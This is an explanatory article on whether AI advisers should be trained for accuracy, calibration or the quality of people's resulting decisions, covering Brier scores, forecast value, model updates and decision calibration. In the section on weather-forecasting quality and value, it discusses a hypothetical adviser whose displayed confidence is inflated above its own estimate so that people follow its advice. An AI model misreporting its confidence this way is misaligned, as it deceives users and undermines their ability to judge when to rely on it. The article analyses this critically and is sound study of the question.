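# Accuracy, calibration or better human decisions: what to train an AI adviser for

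## What accuracy, calibration and human performance measure

An AI adviser answers a person's question, usually with a number for how sure it is, and leaves the decision to the person. Examples are an image classifier whose output a radiologist consults while reading a scan, and a chatbot that someone asks whether a rash needs a doctor. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement AI assistance. It separates assistance from combination, where a formula merges the person's judgement with the model's, and from delegation, where each case goes either to the model or to a person. Assistance is by far the most common of the three, but the result depends on what the person does with the advice, which complicates the work of building the model.

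A developer can train an AI adviser for accuracy, so that more of its answers are right, or for calibration, so that its confidence matches how often it is right. The developer can also train it for downstream human performance, which is the quality of the decisions people reach after they receive its advice. These targets are usually compatible, since a more accurate model gives better advice and well-calibrated confidence helps people judge when to take it. But they can conflict, as some simple arithmetic will show once the terms are defined.

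### Accuracy, calibration and reliance

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's top answer is correct. It is the easiest of the measures to understand, but it is also easy to misread. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, the online guide of a joint working group of meteorologists, gives the example of an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster correctly predicted rain on 82 days and dry weather on 222, for an accuracy of 83% (304 of 365 days). But it rained on only 105 days, so someone who predicted dry weather every day would have scored 71%. In a desert with ten wet days a year, the same habit would score 97%. Accuracy also does not measure confidence. A correct answer given with 51% confidence counts the same as one given with 99%, and the same is true of wrong answers.

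A model is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often its forecasts come true. For example, 70% of the forecasts to which it assigns a probability of 70% come true. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so no single outcome can show that a forecast of 70% was badly calibrated.

Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration more exactly, relative to a rule that sorts cases into groups. A model is calibrated with respect to that rule if the probability it gives for each case equals the frequency of the outcome in that case's group. How strict this requirement is depends on the rule. If all the cases form one group, a model passes by giving the overall frequency (the base rate) every time. If each case is its own group, a model passes only if it gives the true probability of each case. The usual rule in machine learning lies between these extremes and groups cases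 by the model's own confidence, so that all the answers at 70% go together. This is what "well calibrated" normally means, and it doesn't indicate how much the model knows.

The most common single number for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving each group weight in proportion to its size:

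ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%. It gets 48 of the 60 right, which is 80%, and 26 of the 40, which is 65%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The ECE depends a little on where the evaluator draws the lines between confidence groups. This matters more when the forecasters are people, because people like round numbers and a line at exactly 60% can move many cases at once. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes its group-based scores with the borderline cases first on one side of the line and then on the other, and averages the two results.

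On the human side, the basic quantity is reliance, which is how far a person follows advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Hegeman and colleagues point out that deciding whether to defer to a model or override it is itself a judgement about probabilities. The person has to base that judgement on the displayed confidence, the probability shown on the screen, which may not be the model's own estimate.

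### The Brier score and its three parts

Accuracy and ECE each leave out something that the other measures. A score that covers both came from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a fair way to mark forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". Let p be the stated probability that the answer is yes, and let y be 1 if it turns out to be yes and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average squared gap:

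Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier added up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are double the ones used now.) A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that this one number splits into three. Murphy's own derivation was long, but a short one exists. Take all the cases to which the forecaster gave the same probability pₖ, and let qₖ be the share of them that came true. Within this group, a fraction qₖ of the cases costs (1 − pₖ)² each and the remainder costs pₖ² each. The average cost is therefore

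qₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − qₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

The term (pₖ − qₖ)² is the price of stating the wrong number. The term qₖ(1 − qₖ) remains even when the number is exactly right, because in a group where 80% of cases come true the outcomes still vary from case to case. Now average over all the groups, with wₖ for the share of cases in group k and ȳ for the base rate. The scatter that remains inside the groups equals the total scatter, ȳ(1 − ȳ), minus the differences between the groups. That gives

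Brier score = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

or, in words, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

"Reliability" is a confusing name because it measures calibration *error*, so its best value is 0. It is also unrelated to reliance. Resolution measures how far the forecaster's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers them. With a base rate of 50%, uncertainty is 0.25, which is also the maximum possible resolution.

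Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers probably the most useful way to think about these terms. It replaces each probability in a forecaster's record with the frequency at which the event occurred when the forecaster gave that probability. Reliability is the amount by which this correction improves the Brier score. Resolution is the amount by which the corrected forecasts beat always forecasting the base rate. Given enough past outcomes, an evaluator can fix poor reliability by making this correction. Poor resolution is harder to fix, because relabelling cannot separate cases that the forecaster could not tell apart. Siegert adds that the three parts of the decomposition add up exactly only if every forecast in a group has the same value, so an evaluator who groups 0.81 with 0.88 should expect a small remainder.

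Brier's paper reports a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed 7% of the time when the forecaster had put the chance below 20%, and half of the time when the forecaster had put it at 80% or more. The forecasts separated wet periods from dry ones, but the highest probabilities were far too high. Hegeman and colleagues used an AI model with the opposite fault. This image classifier told immature white blood cells, a possible sign of cancer, from mature ones with about 94% accuracy, but its probabilities were much closer to 50% than that accuracy warranted. The researchers moved the probabilities towards 0 and 1 with a formula that kept each one on the same side of 50%. The reliability term fell from 0.036 to 0.005, and accuracy did not change.

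Resolution can be high even when the forecasts are wrong. An adviser that gets every case backwards with total confidence still separates the cases perfectly, so its resolution is the full 0.25. But its reliability is 1, the worst possible value, and its Brier score is 1 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.

The same algebra explains why the Brier score became a standard. Let q now stand for the probability the forecaster believes. The forecaster's expected score from reporting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A scoring rule is proper if the expected score is best when forecasters report the probability they believe. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. For example, if the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without the square, a forecaster who believes 80% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% but only 0.20 for reporting 100%. Under the Brier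 score, the same exaggeration raises the expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.20. Brier wrote that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

The formulas for accuracy, ECE and the Brier score don't include a user, so a developer can compute all three on a fixed benchmark, a set of questions with known answers, without showing the model to anyone. Measuring downstream human performance requires a person, or at least a model of one.

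### Three advisers and the people who use them

Three hypothetical advisers answer a long run of yes-or-no questions in which "yes" is correct half of the time. A blank adviser gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 on every question. A calibrated adviser gives either 0.8 or 0.2, and the answer it favours is right 80% of the time. An overconfident adviser always favours the same answer as the calibrated one, so it is also right 80% of the time, but it gives 0.9 or 0.1.

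| Adviser | Probability of "yes" | Accuracy | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 0.8 or 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 0.9 or 0.1 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The blank adviser always gives 50%, and the answer is "yes" 50% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns anything from it. The calibrated adviser's penalty is 0.04 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The overconfident adviser's penalty is smaller when it is right (0.01) but larger when it is wrong (0.81), for an average of 0.17. It does not beat the calibrated adviser on any measure in the table. The two have the same knowledge and resolution, so the 0.01 difference comes entirely from reliability.

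Suppose a person accepts advice only when the displayed confidence is 85% or more, and otherwise answers alone and is right 60% of the time. The calibrated adviser never shows more than 80%, so the person ignores it and stays at 60%. The overconfident adviser always shows 90%, so the person always follows it and is right 80% of the time. The person therefore does 20 percentage points better with the overconfident adviser, even though it has the worse score.

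If the person is instead right 90% of the time alone and the cutoff stays at 85%, they still ignore the calibrated adviser. This is now fortunate, because their accuracy stays at 90%. With the overconfident adviser, they still follow the advice, and their accuracy falls ten points to 80%.

The weaker person with the calibrated adviser under-relies, and the stronger person with the overconfident adviser over-relies. If the person and the adviser make their mistakes independently, then in 100 questions the weaker person gets 32 wrong by rejecting right advice and avoids a mistake by rejecting wrong advice 12 times, for a net loss of 20. The stronger person gives up a right answer for a wrong one 18 times and a wrong answer for a right one 8 times, for a net loss of 10. Nobody in the example achieves complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone, but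 a person who could tell which side was right at each disagreement would reach 92% in the weaker case and 98% in the stronger.

These results depend on the 85% cutoff, which suits neither person. Each should accept advice that is right more often than they are alone, so the cutoff should be 60% for the weaker person and 90% for the stronger one. With those cutoffs, the calibrated adviser raises the weaker person to 80% and leaves the stronger one at 90%, the better of the two results in both cases. The inflated number therefore helps only by offsetting a mistake in the user's cutoff, and it is inflated even for users who haven't made that mistake. A user who is right 85% of the time alone, and who reasonably accepts advice above 85%, will see 90% on the screen, follow the advice, and fall to 80%.

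Accuracy predicts who gets help no better than calibration does. Suppose the developer replaces the overconfident adviser with a model that is right 84% of the time and always shows 84% confidence. The new model is more accurate and perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score drops from 0.17 to about 0.13. But the weaker person, who followed the old adviser, ignores advice shown with less than 85% confidence. That person goes back to answering alone, and their accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If the new model were right 86% of the time and showed 86%, the person would follow it and reach 86% accuracy.

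This small example shows nearly everything in dispute between the three targets. Training on accuracy alone does not distinguish the calibrated adviser from the overconfident one, while training on the Brier score slightly favours the calibrated one. Training on the decisions people make favours whichever display suits the people in the training data. If those people are a mixture of the two kinds described here, the overconfident display wins on average once more than a third of them are the weaker kind, but the stronger ones then make worse decisions. Much also depends on whether real people behave anything like a fixed cutoff. Their behaviour may also change, because a user who tracks the adviser's results will eventually notice that "90%" comes true 80% of the time, discount it and stop following the advice, which eliminates the twenty-point gain.

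### Quality and value in weather forecasting

Long before AI advisers existed, weather forecasters faced the complaint that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful ones. In 1950 Brier listed this among the main complaints about checking forecasts, and wrote that the subject had been controversial for more than half a century. According to Murphy, it received little attention before about 1880. In 1884 a Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experimental programme of tornado forecasts.

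Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three things that people mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster really thinks. Quality is the match between forecasts and what then happens. Value is the benefit that decision-makers get from using the forecasts. Brooks and Doswell (1996) restated the scheme as a set of questions, including one about "benefits (or losses)" to users. The strong performer who drops from 90% to 80% is an example of such a loss.

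In Murphy's terms, accuracy, calibration and the Brier score all measure quality, while downstream human performance is value. A forecast is consistent, in his sense, if it matches the forecaster's own estimate. The overconfident adviser may display 90% because that is its own, mistaken estimate, or its own estimate may be 80% and someone has raised the display to 90% so that people will listen. The Brier score is 0.17 and the user sees the same screen in both cases, but only the raised display is inconsistent.

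Examples in the JWGFVR guide show that a high-quality forecast can have little value and a low-quality one can be useful. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. A model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but puts each one in the wrong spot does badly on most standard scores, yet it may be what a forecaster needs to write a public warning. At airports, where missing a fog has serious consequences, the guide accepts that forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting fog too often, even though a squared-error score penalizes this heavily. These forecasters resemble the overconfident adviser, except that they bias the forecast because of the consequences of a miss rather than the stubbornness of the listener.

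Two perfectly calibrated forecasters with the same Brier score can differ in value. Hegeman and colleagues construct such a pair for a clinician who must decide whether to treat. The first system gives 0% to a sixth of its patients, 100% to another sixth, and 50% to everyone else. The second gives about 21% to half of its patients and about 79% to the other half. Both have a resolution of 1/12. The clinician treats anyone whose probability exceeds a threshold t, and each treated patient adds the probability minus t to the total benefit. When the treatment is mild and a missed case is serious, t might be 1/4. The first system is then worth 0.292 per patient and the second 0.269, because the clinician will treat nearly everybody and benefits most from knowing who definitely does not need treatment. At a threshold of 1/2, the first system is worth only 0.083 and the second 0.144, because a probability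 of 50% doesn't help the clinician decide when the threshold is also 50%. A score that ignores the threshold therefore cannot rank the two systems correctly in both cases.

Murphy also noted that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises if the many aspects of quality are not taken into account. With the 85% cutoff, for example, an honest adviser can improve from 60% to 84% without changing a single decision, and a small further improvement can then change all of them. User studies also show that quality and value can diverge. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one in which a better model lowered the performance of the people working with it, and another in which people did better with skewed confidence than with calibrated confidence.

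## The case for making the model as accurate as possible

A developer who trains for accuracy alone can accept that a more accurate model sometimes makes its users perform worse. On this view, the harm comes from how people use the advice, and the remedy is to teach them to use it better. A less accurate model might suit their present habits, but they would lose information that they could have learned to use.

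### Why better information can't hurt an ideal user

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines information source A as more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, someone using A can achieve any result that they could achieve using B. This must hold for every set of possible actions and every way of weighing mistakes.

Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 80%, whether the true answer is yes or no. Someone with only the 90% adviser can imitate the weaker one by reversing each answer with probability 1/8. The altered answers are right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time. Because this is possible, the 90% adviser is never the worse one to have. Blackwell also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers: if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second is equivalent to a noisy copy of the first. *Equivalent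 Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the result to the general case.

An AI adviser adds to what a person already knows. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the value of information as how much it would reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. This value cannot be negative, because the person can always ignore the advice. Amin and colleagues interpret rising scores on a fixed benchmark as evidence that this value is rising.

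The value can be large even when neither the person nor the model is much use alone. In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI, working from different evidence, each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A patient flagged by one of them, with the other's opinion unknown, has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, while a patient flagged by both has an 83% chance. If treatment requires a high probability of disease, neither flag could justify it alone.

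A more accurate adviser is not always more informative in Blackwell's sense. For example, a balanced adviser might be right about 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, while a cautious adviser catches every sick patient but also flags a quarter of the healthy ones. If half of the patients are sick, the balanced adviser is right 90% of the time and the cautious one 87.5%. But if treating a healthy patient does one unit of harm and missing a sick one does 20, following the balanced adviser causes 105 units of harm per 100 patients, compared with 50 from treating everybody and 12.5 from following the cautious adviser. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* points out that when neither adviser is a noisy copy of the other, as here, no ranking of the two holds for every decision.

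This gap in the argument may be small in practice, because a model whose predictions carry more information will often make fewer mistakes of both kinds. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tests this directly by comparing several image models across a family of scoring rules broad enough to represent every decision problem. One model scored slightly better than the others under every rule, so a developer could have recommended it without knowing how it would be used.

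### Scoring without choosing a user

Accuracy is also easy to measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 58,752 answers from 18 models and used another model to grade them. A developer can repeat such a test on every new version, and the result doesn't depend on which people took part. A study of human decisions needs new participants each time, because the previous ones have already learned something about the adviser.

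It is also unclear whose decisions to train for. One model serves many people, and a display that helps users who rely too little on the model's advice can mislead those who rely on it too much. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried fitting model updates to individual users, and the improvement was about 4% for some users and 60% for others. People also change their habits as they gain experience, so a model fitted to this year's users may not suit them next year, whereas the correct answers to most questions stay the same.

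Finally, the gain from following a model grows as the model improves. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time alone. Following an 80% accurate adviser on every question adds 10 percentage points, and knowing exactly when to override it could add at most another 20. With a 98% accurate adviser, following it on every question adds 28 points, and knowing exactly when to override it could add at most another 2. So as the model improves, there is less to gain from adjusting its advice to the user, provided that the user follows it.

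Models have already outperformed unaided people on some tasks chosen to favour people. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that people find easy and that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. Individuals working without tools got 91% of the original questions right, but this overstates their ability because the researchers had dropped every question that more than one person in four missed. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the full set right on a single try.

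### Updates that break learned trust

A doctor uses a model that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a 98% accurate version that makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor, still trusting it on them, makes mistakes that the old version would not have caused. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem, and its workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), uses the doctor as its example.

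The researchers built a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to do the task themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong. Marvin was right 80% of the time and made its mistakes on a simple class of objects, such as blue squares. Workers who accepted the advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, for no gain or loss. Accepting all the advice earned nothing on average, so only workers who learned where Marvin failed could expect to make money.

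After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, its mistakes stayed in the same class. For others, they shrank to part of that class, such as small blue squares, so the update introduced no new errors. For a third group, Marvin made new errors on objects it had previously judged correctly. Updates without new errors raised workers' scores. Until they relearned when to trust Marvin, workers whose update introduced new errors scored lower than workers who kept the old 80% model.

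With these payments, the damage can be large. A worker who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after relearning. In the worst case, all of the new errors fall on objects where the worker trusts Marvin. A worker who keeps the old habits then accepts Marvin's advice on 80 of every 100 objects, is wrong on 15 of those 80, and earns an average of 0.2 cents per object. That is 3 cents less per object than without the update, and the worker has to judge 15 objects after relearning to make up the loss on one.

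Bansal and colleagues next checked whether ordinary training produces such updates. They trained classifiers on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and counted how many of the old model's right answers the new one also got right. The score in the table is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Prediction | Type of model | Score with 200 examples | Score with 5,000 examples | Right answers kept |
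|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit default | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Credit default | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

Every model improved, but each lost at least 24% of its earlier right answers. The proposed remedy is an extra penalty during training:

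L_c = L + λ_c · D

Here L is the usual loss for the new model's prediction. D equals the same loss on cases the old model got right, and zero on all others. So with λ_c = 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts twice as much as any other mistake. Raising λ_c preserved more of the old model's right answers, but it reduced performance, slightly at first and then by larger amounts.

For a defender of accuracy, this penalty's most useful feature is that it requires no information about users. A developer can apply it with a fixed benchmark, using only the old model's answers and the correct ones. An update that introduces no new errors is also safe for every user, whatever they have learned to trust.

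The defender can add that the damage is temporary. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), people and models together eventually perform as well as before as users relearn, though the drop could endanger patients in the meantime. Relearning may take much longer in a hospital than in the game, because Marvin's users learned at once whether they had been right, while a doctor may wait a month to find out whether a patient comes back.

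Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied successive versions of small open models. On one programming test, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of them. Another update changed the answer to "What is the loudest animal on Earth?" from the blue whale to the howler monkey. The researchers tried sending risky questions back to the old model, but no single way of identifying those questions worked best for every task and update. Smaller updates may also help. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that major overhauls of a model broke many previously correct judgements about search results, while minor updates broke fewer.

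### High scores and erratic errors

Marvin's mistakes followed a rule that people could learn, but the mistakes of current language models are harder to predict. AI has contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but some models still miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and don't show which tasks it can be relied on to do every time.

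Their test has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate each model's consistency, meaning how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a family, four for each question. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on consistency. Small differences in single-try accuracy also became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) but 29.4 points behind on consistency (63.0% against 92.4%).

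Users would have trouble anticipating these failures. Among the 12 best models, in most families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A model's success on one question is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed on a nearly identical one.

A person's own sense of difficulty is no better a guide to which answers are wrong. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across question types. Models almost always solved logical deduction questions, where people did worst, but had trouble counting objects, which people found easy. Someone who double-checks the answers that seem hard will therefore tend to check the wrong ones. Many mistakes also looked plausible, with about 40% off by one or wrong in a single element. At 98% accuracy, a user sees an average of one error in 50 answers, which gives them few examples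 to learn from.

One reply is that these figures overstate the everyday problem. The researchers chose questions that had made models fail, and the single-try error rate applies to a person who asks a question once. The consistency score is also a fixed benchmark, so developers can train for it as they do for accuracy. More reasoning before answering has already raised the consistency of Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual questions.

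Unpredictable errors can even support the case for accuracy. If users can't tell which answers are wrong, learning when to override the model won't help them much, and the surest way to help them is to reduce the number of errors. The exception is a model that can warn users when it may be wrong, but training for accuracy doesn't reward such warnings, because a lucky guess scores as well as an answer the model knows.

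### The assumption about users

Blackwell's result describes what people could achieve with better information, but they achieve it only if they respond to that information correctly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows that if a person consistently distorts the probability that the evidence supports, there is almost always some decision in which more information makes that person worse off. The only exception is a kind of aversion to extreme beliefs, and it applies only to questions with two possible answers. Among rules that make a person's belief a fixed function of the probability the evidence supports, only Bayes' law, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, guarantees both that more information never hurts and that it always helps with some decision.

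Whitmeyer's examples use a gamble that pays 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only when the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. A person who starts at 50% would decline. They then receive advice that justifies raising their estimate to 56%, but they overreact, raise it to 63%, and accept the gamble. Their expected loss is about 1.9, whereas without the advice they would have declined and lost nothing.

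People who react too weakly are safer, because their weak reactions never make advice worse than no advice. But better advice can help them less than worse advice. Suppose a person moves only half as far from 50% as the evidence warrants. One adviser reports either 0% or 75%. The person treats 75% as 62.5%, takes the gamble, and gains 5 per question on average. A more informative adviser splits the 75% cases evenly into 62.5% and 87.5%. When the adviser says 62.5%, the person treats it as 56% and turns down a favourable gamble, so the average gain falls to about 4.6.

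Amin and colleagues examine a different mistake, counting shared evidence twice. Suppose a doctor estimates a quantity by averaging four equally reliable clues, with an average squared error of 0.25. An AI that has seen only one of those clues gives its own estimate. If the doctor treats it as independent evidence, the error rises to 0.28. If the AI has instead seen 16 such clues, including the doctor's four, the error falls to 0.07 even though the doctor still double-counts. In this model, a sufficiently accurate AI more than makes up for the double-counting, but its error alone would be 0.0625, so the doctor's contribution makes the result slightly worse. Amin and colleagues conclude that unless people get better at using AI, it will eventually be better to let the AI decide alone.

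People can learn to use an AI better, at least under good conditions. Marvin's users did, and *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that users of a translation system gradually got better at asking for a new translation only when they needed one. These findings don't settle whether people make better decisions in real work when they are given accurate AI. The case for training on accuracy alone depends on that, because it assumes that people use better information well or can be taught to.

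## The case for calibrated confidence

A model trained only for accuracy gives its most likely answer, but that isn't always the right answer to act on. If the chance of frost is 30%, "no frost" is the better prediction, yet a grower whose trees would die in a frost should protect them. How high the probability must be to justify acting depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the user usually knows this better than the model does. A calibrated adviser gives the user a probability they can combine with that knowledge to make the decision.

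### From a probability to a decision

Let p be the probability of frost. Let L_FP be the cost of a false alarm, which means protecting the crop when no frost comes, and let L_FN be the cost of a miss, which means leaving it unprotected in a frost. Both costs are relative to the right choice, which costs nothing. Protecting the crop has an expected cost of (1 − p) · L_FP, and leaving it has an expected cost of p · L_FN. Protecting is at least as good when

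(1 − p) · L_FP ≤ p · L_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ L_FP / (L_FP + L_FN)

A false alarm might cost a citrus grower 1 and a miss 9, so the threshold for protecting the crop is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A cabbage grower has a hardier crop, so both mistakes might cost 1, which makes the threshold 50%. When the forecast is 30%, only the citrus grower should protect the crop.

Suppose a calibrated model forecasts 100 nights. It gives a 5% chance of frost on 60 nights, 30% on 20 nights and 80% on the other 20, and frost comes on 3, 6 and 16 of those nights, respectively. The table shows what the season costs each grower if they make the best use of the information they see.

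| What the growers see | Cost to the citrus grower | Cost to the cabbage grower |
|---|---|---|
| "25%" every night (the base rate) | 75 | 25 |
| "Frost" if the chance is above 50%, otherwise "no frost" | 75 | 13 |
| "Frost" if the chance is above 10%, otherwise "no frost" | 45 | 21 |
| The probability itself | 45 | 13 |

A 50% cutoff gives the most accurate yes-or-no answer, which is right on 87 nights out of 100. But frost comes on 9 of its 80 "no frost" nights, or about 11%, so the citrus grower has to protect the trees every night and gains nothing from the advice. A 10% cutoff gives an answer that is right on only 79 nights, but it suits the citrus grower much better and the cabbage grower worse. The probability serves both growers, and would serve a third with different costs. In Blackwell's terms, the probability is at least as informative as either yes-or-no answer, because anyone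 can work out either answer from it.

### What the growers can rely on

Calibration makes the threshold rule safe to use. On the 20 nights with a 30% forecast, protecting the trees costs the citrus grower 14 and leaving them costs 54, exactly as the forecast implies. The costs also match the forecasts at 5% and 80%. So no other fixed way of turning forecasts into actions, such as adding ten points to each forecast or ignoring everything below 40%, can cost less on average. The grower can also calculate the season's expected cost of 45 in advance.

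Calibration doesn't guarantee that each night's probability is the best one available. For example, ten of the 20 nights with a 30% forecast might have been cloudy with no frost, and the other ten clear with six frosts. The 30% forecast is still calibrated, but a model that used cloud cover could have forecast 0% for the cloudy nights and 60% for the clear ones. Its higher resolution would have cut the citrus grower's cost from 45 to 35 and the cabbage grower's from 13 to 11. The guarantee also doesn't cover a grower who can see the clouds, because that grower's best rule depends on more than the forecast.

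The guarantee also assumes that users act at the threshold implied by what they stand to gain or lose. It doesn't cover the person who follows advice only when the display shows 85% or more, and who did better with an inflated number. But that mistake is easier to correct when the numbers are calibrated. Someone can explain that advice shown at 80% is right 80% of the time, or software can apply the threshold once the person enters the possible gains and losses. With an inflated display, the same help would lead people to follow some advice they should reject.

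### Forecasts for users with unknown costs

A developer who doesn't know the users' costs might train for a good Brier score. Suppose this produces a frost model that gives 8% on 20 nights when it should give 30%. Its Brier score is 0.112, a little worse than the calibrated model's 0.103 and far better than the 0.188 for giving the base rate of 25% every night. But 8% is below the citrus grower's threshold, so the grower leaves the trees uncovered on those nights and the cost rises from 45 to 85. With the base rate, the cost would have been 75.

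*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is general. It measures a user's regret, which is how much worse the user does by trusting the forecasts than by using the base rate every time. Optimizing for any single scoring rule, including the Brier score, cannot guarantee low regret for every user, but calibration can. If the calibration error per forecast shrinks towards zero, so does every user's average regret, however bad each kind of mistake is for them.

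However, this guarantee doesn't require full calibration. For example, a model that gives 90% to events that always happen and 10% to events that never do, with equal numbers of each, is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.10. But nobody is worse off for using it, because users with thresholds between 10% and 90% make no mistakes and everyone else acts as they would have with the base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose a measure that counts only harmful errors. The U-calibration error of a series of forecasts is the largest regret under any proper scoring rule with bounded scores. Keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to protect every user. This is also easier than keeping calibration error low when outcomes follow no learnable pattern. Over T forecasts, the total calibration error of any method can grow at least as fast as T^0.528, and the best guarantee the paper cites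 is T^(2/3). The paper's own method holds U-calibration error to about T^(1/2). For a million forecasts, ignoring constants, these come to about 1,500, 10,000 and 1,000. An evaluator can also estimate U-calibration error to within a factor of two by finding the largest regret among users with a single threshold, like the two growers.

Forecasts with more than two possible outcomes are harder to calibrate. A model that distinguishes seven skin conditions gives a probability for each. Protecting every user would require that, among cases given the same list of seven probabilities, each condition occurs as often as the list predicts. Even with probabilities rounded to tenths, there are 8,008 possible lists, and few datasets contain enough cases of each to check. Developers usually check only the confidence in the top answer, as ECE does.

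That weaker check is enough for very few users. According to *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021), it is exactly what someone needs if they only choose between accepting an answer and abstaining, and all wrong answers are equally bad. A doctor choosing a treatment also needs reliable probabilities for the other possible diagnoses. Two patients might each have a 60% chance of a harmless mole, but the other 40% could be melanoma for one and a different harmless growth for the other. A model can be perfectly calibrated on the 60% and still assign the other 40% to the wrong diagnosis.

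Zhao and colleagues' alternative, decision calibration, asks for accuracy only where it could affect a decision. Let ℓ be a user's loss function, which gives the cost of each action under each outcome, and let δ be a rule for choosing an action from the forecast p̂. The forecasts are decision-calibrated for a set of loss functions if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))]

where Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn with the forecast's own probabilities. The left side is the loss the user expects, and the right side is the loss they really incur. The two must match for every loss function in the set, and for every rule that would be best under one of those loss functions.

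Users therefore can't gain by borrowing a rule designed for someone else's losses. A user's own rule minimizes their expected loss for each forecast, so it also has the lowest expected loss overall. Since expected and real losses match for both rules, its real loss is no higher than the borrowed rule's. Zhao and colleagues warn that this holds on average over the population and isn't guaranteed for an individual patient.

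If users choose from a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed becomes manageable. To correct the forecasts, an algorithm searches for the way of grouping them by recommended action that gives the largest average gaps between forecasts and outcomes. It then shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's gap and searches again.

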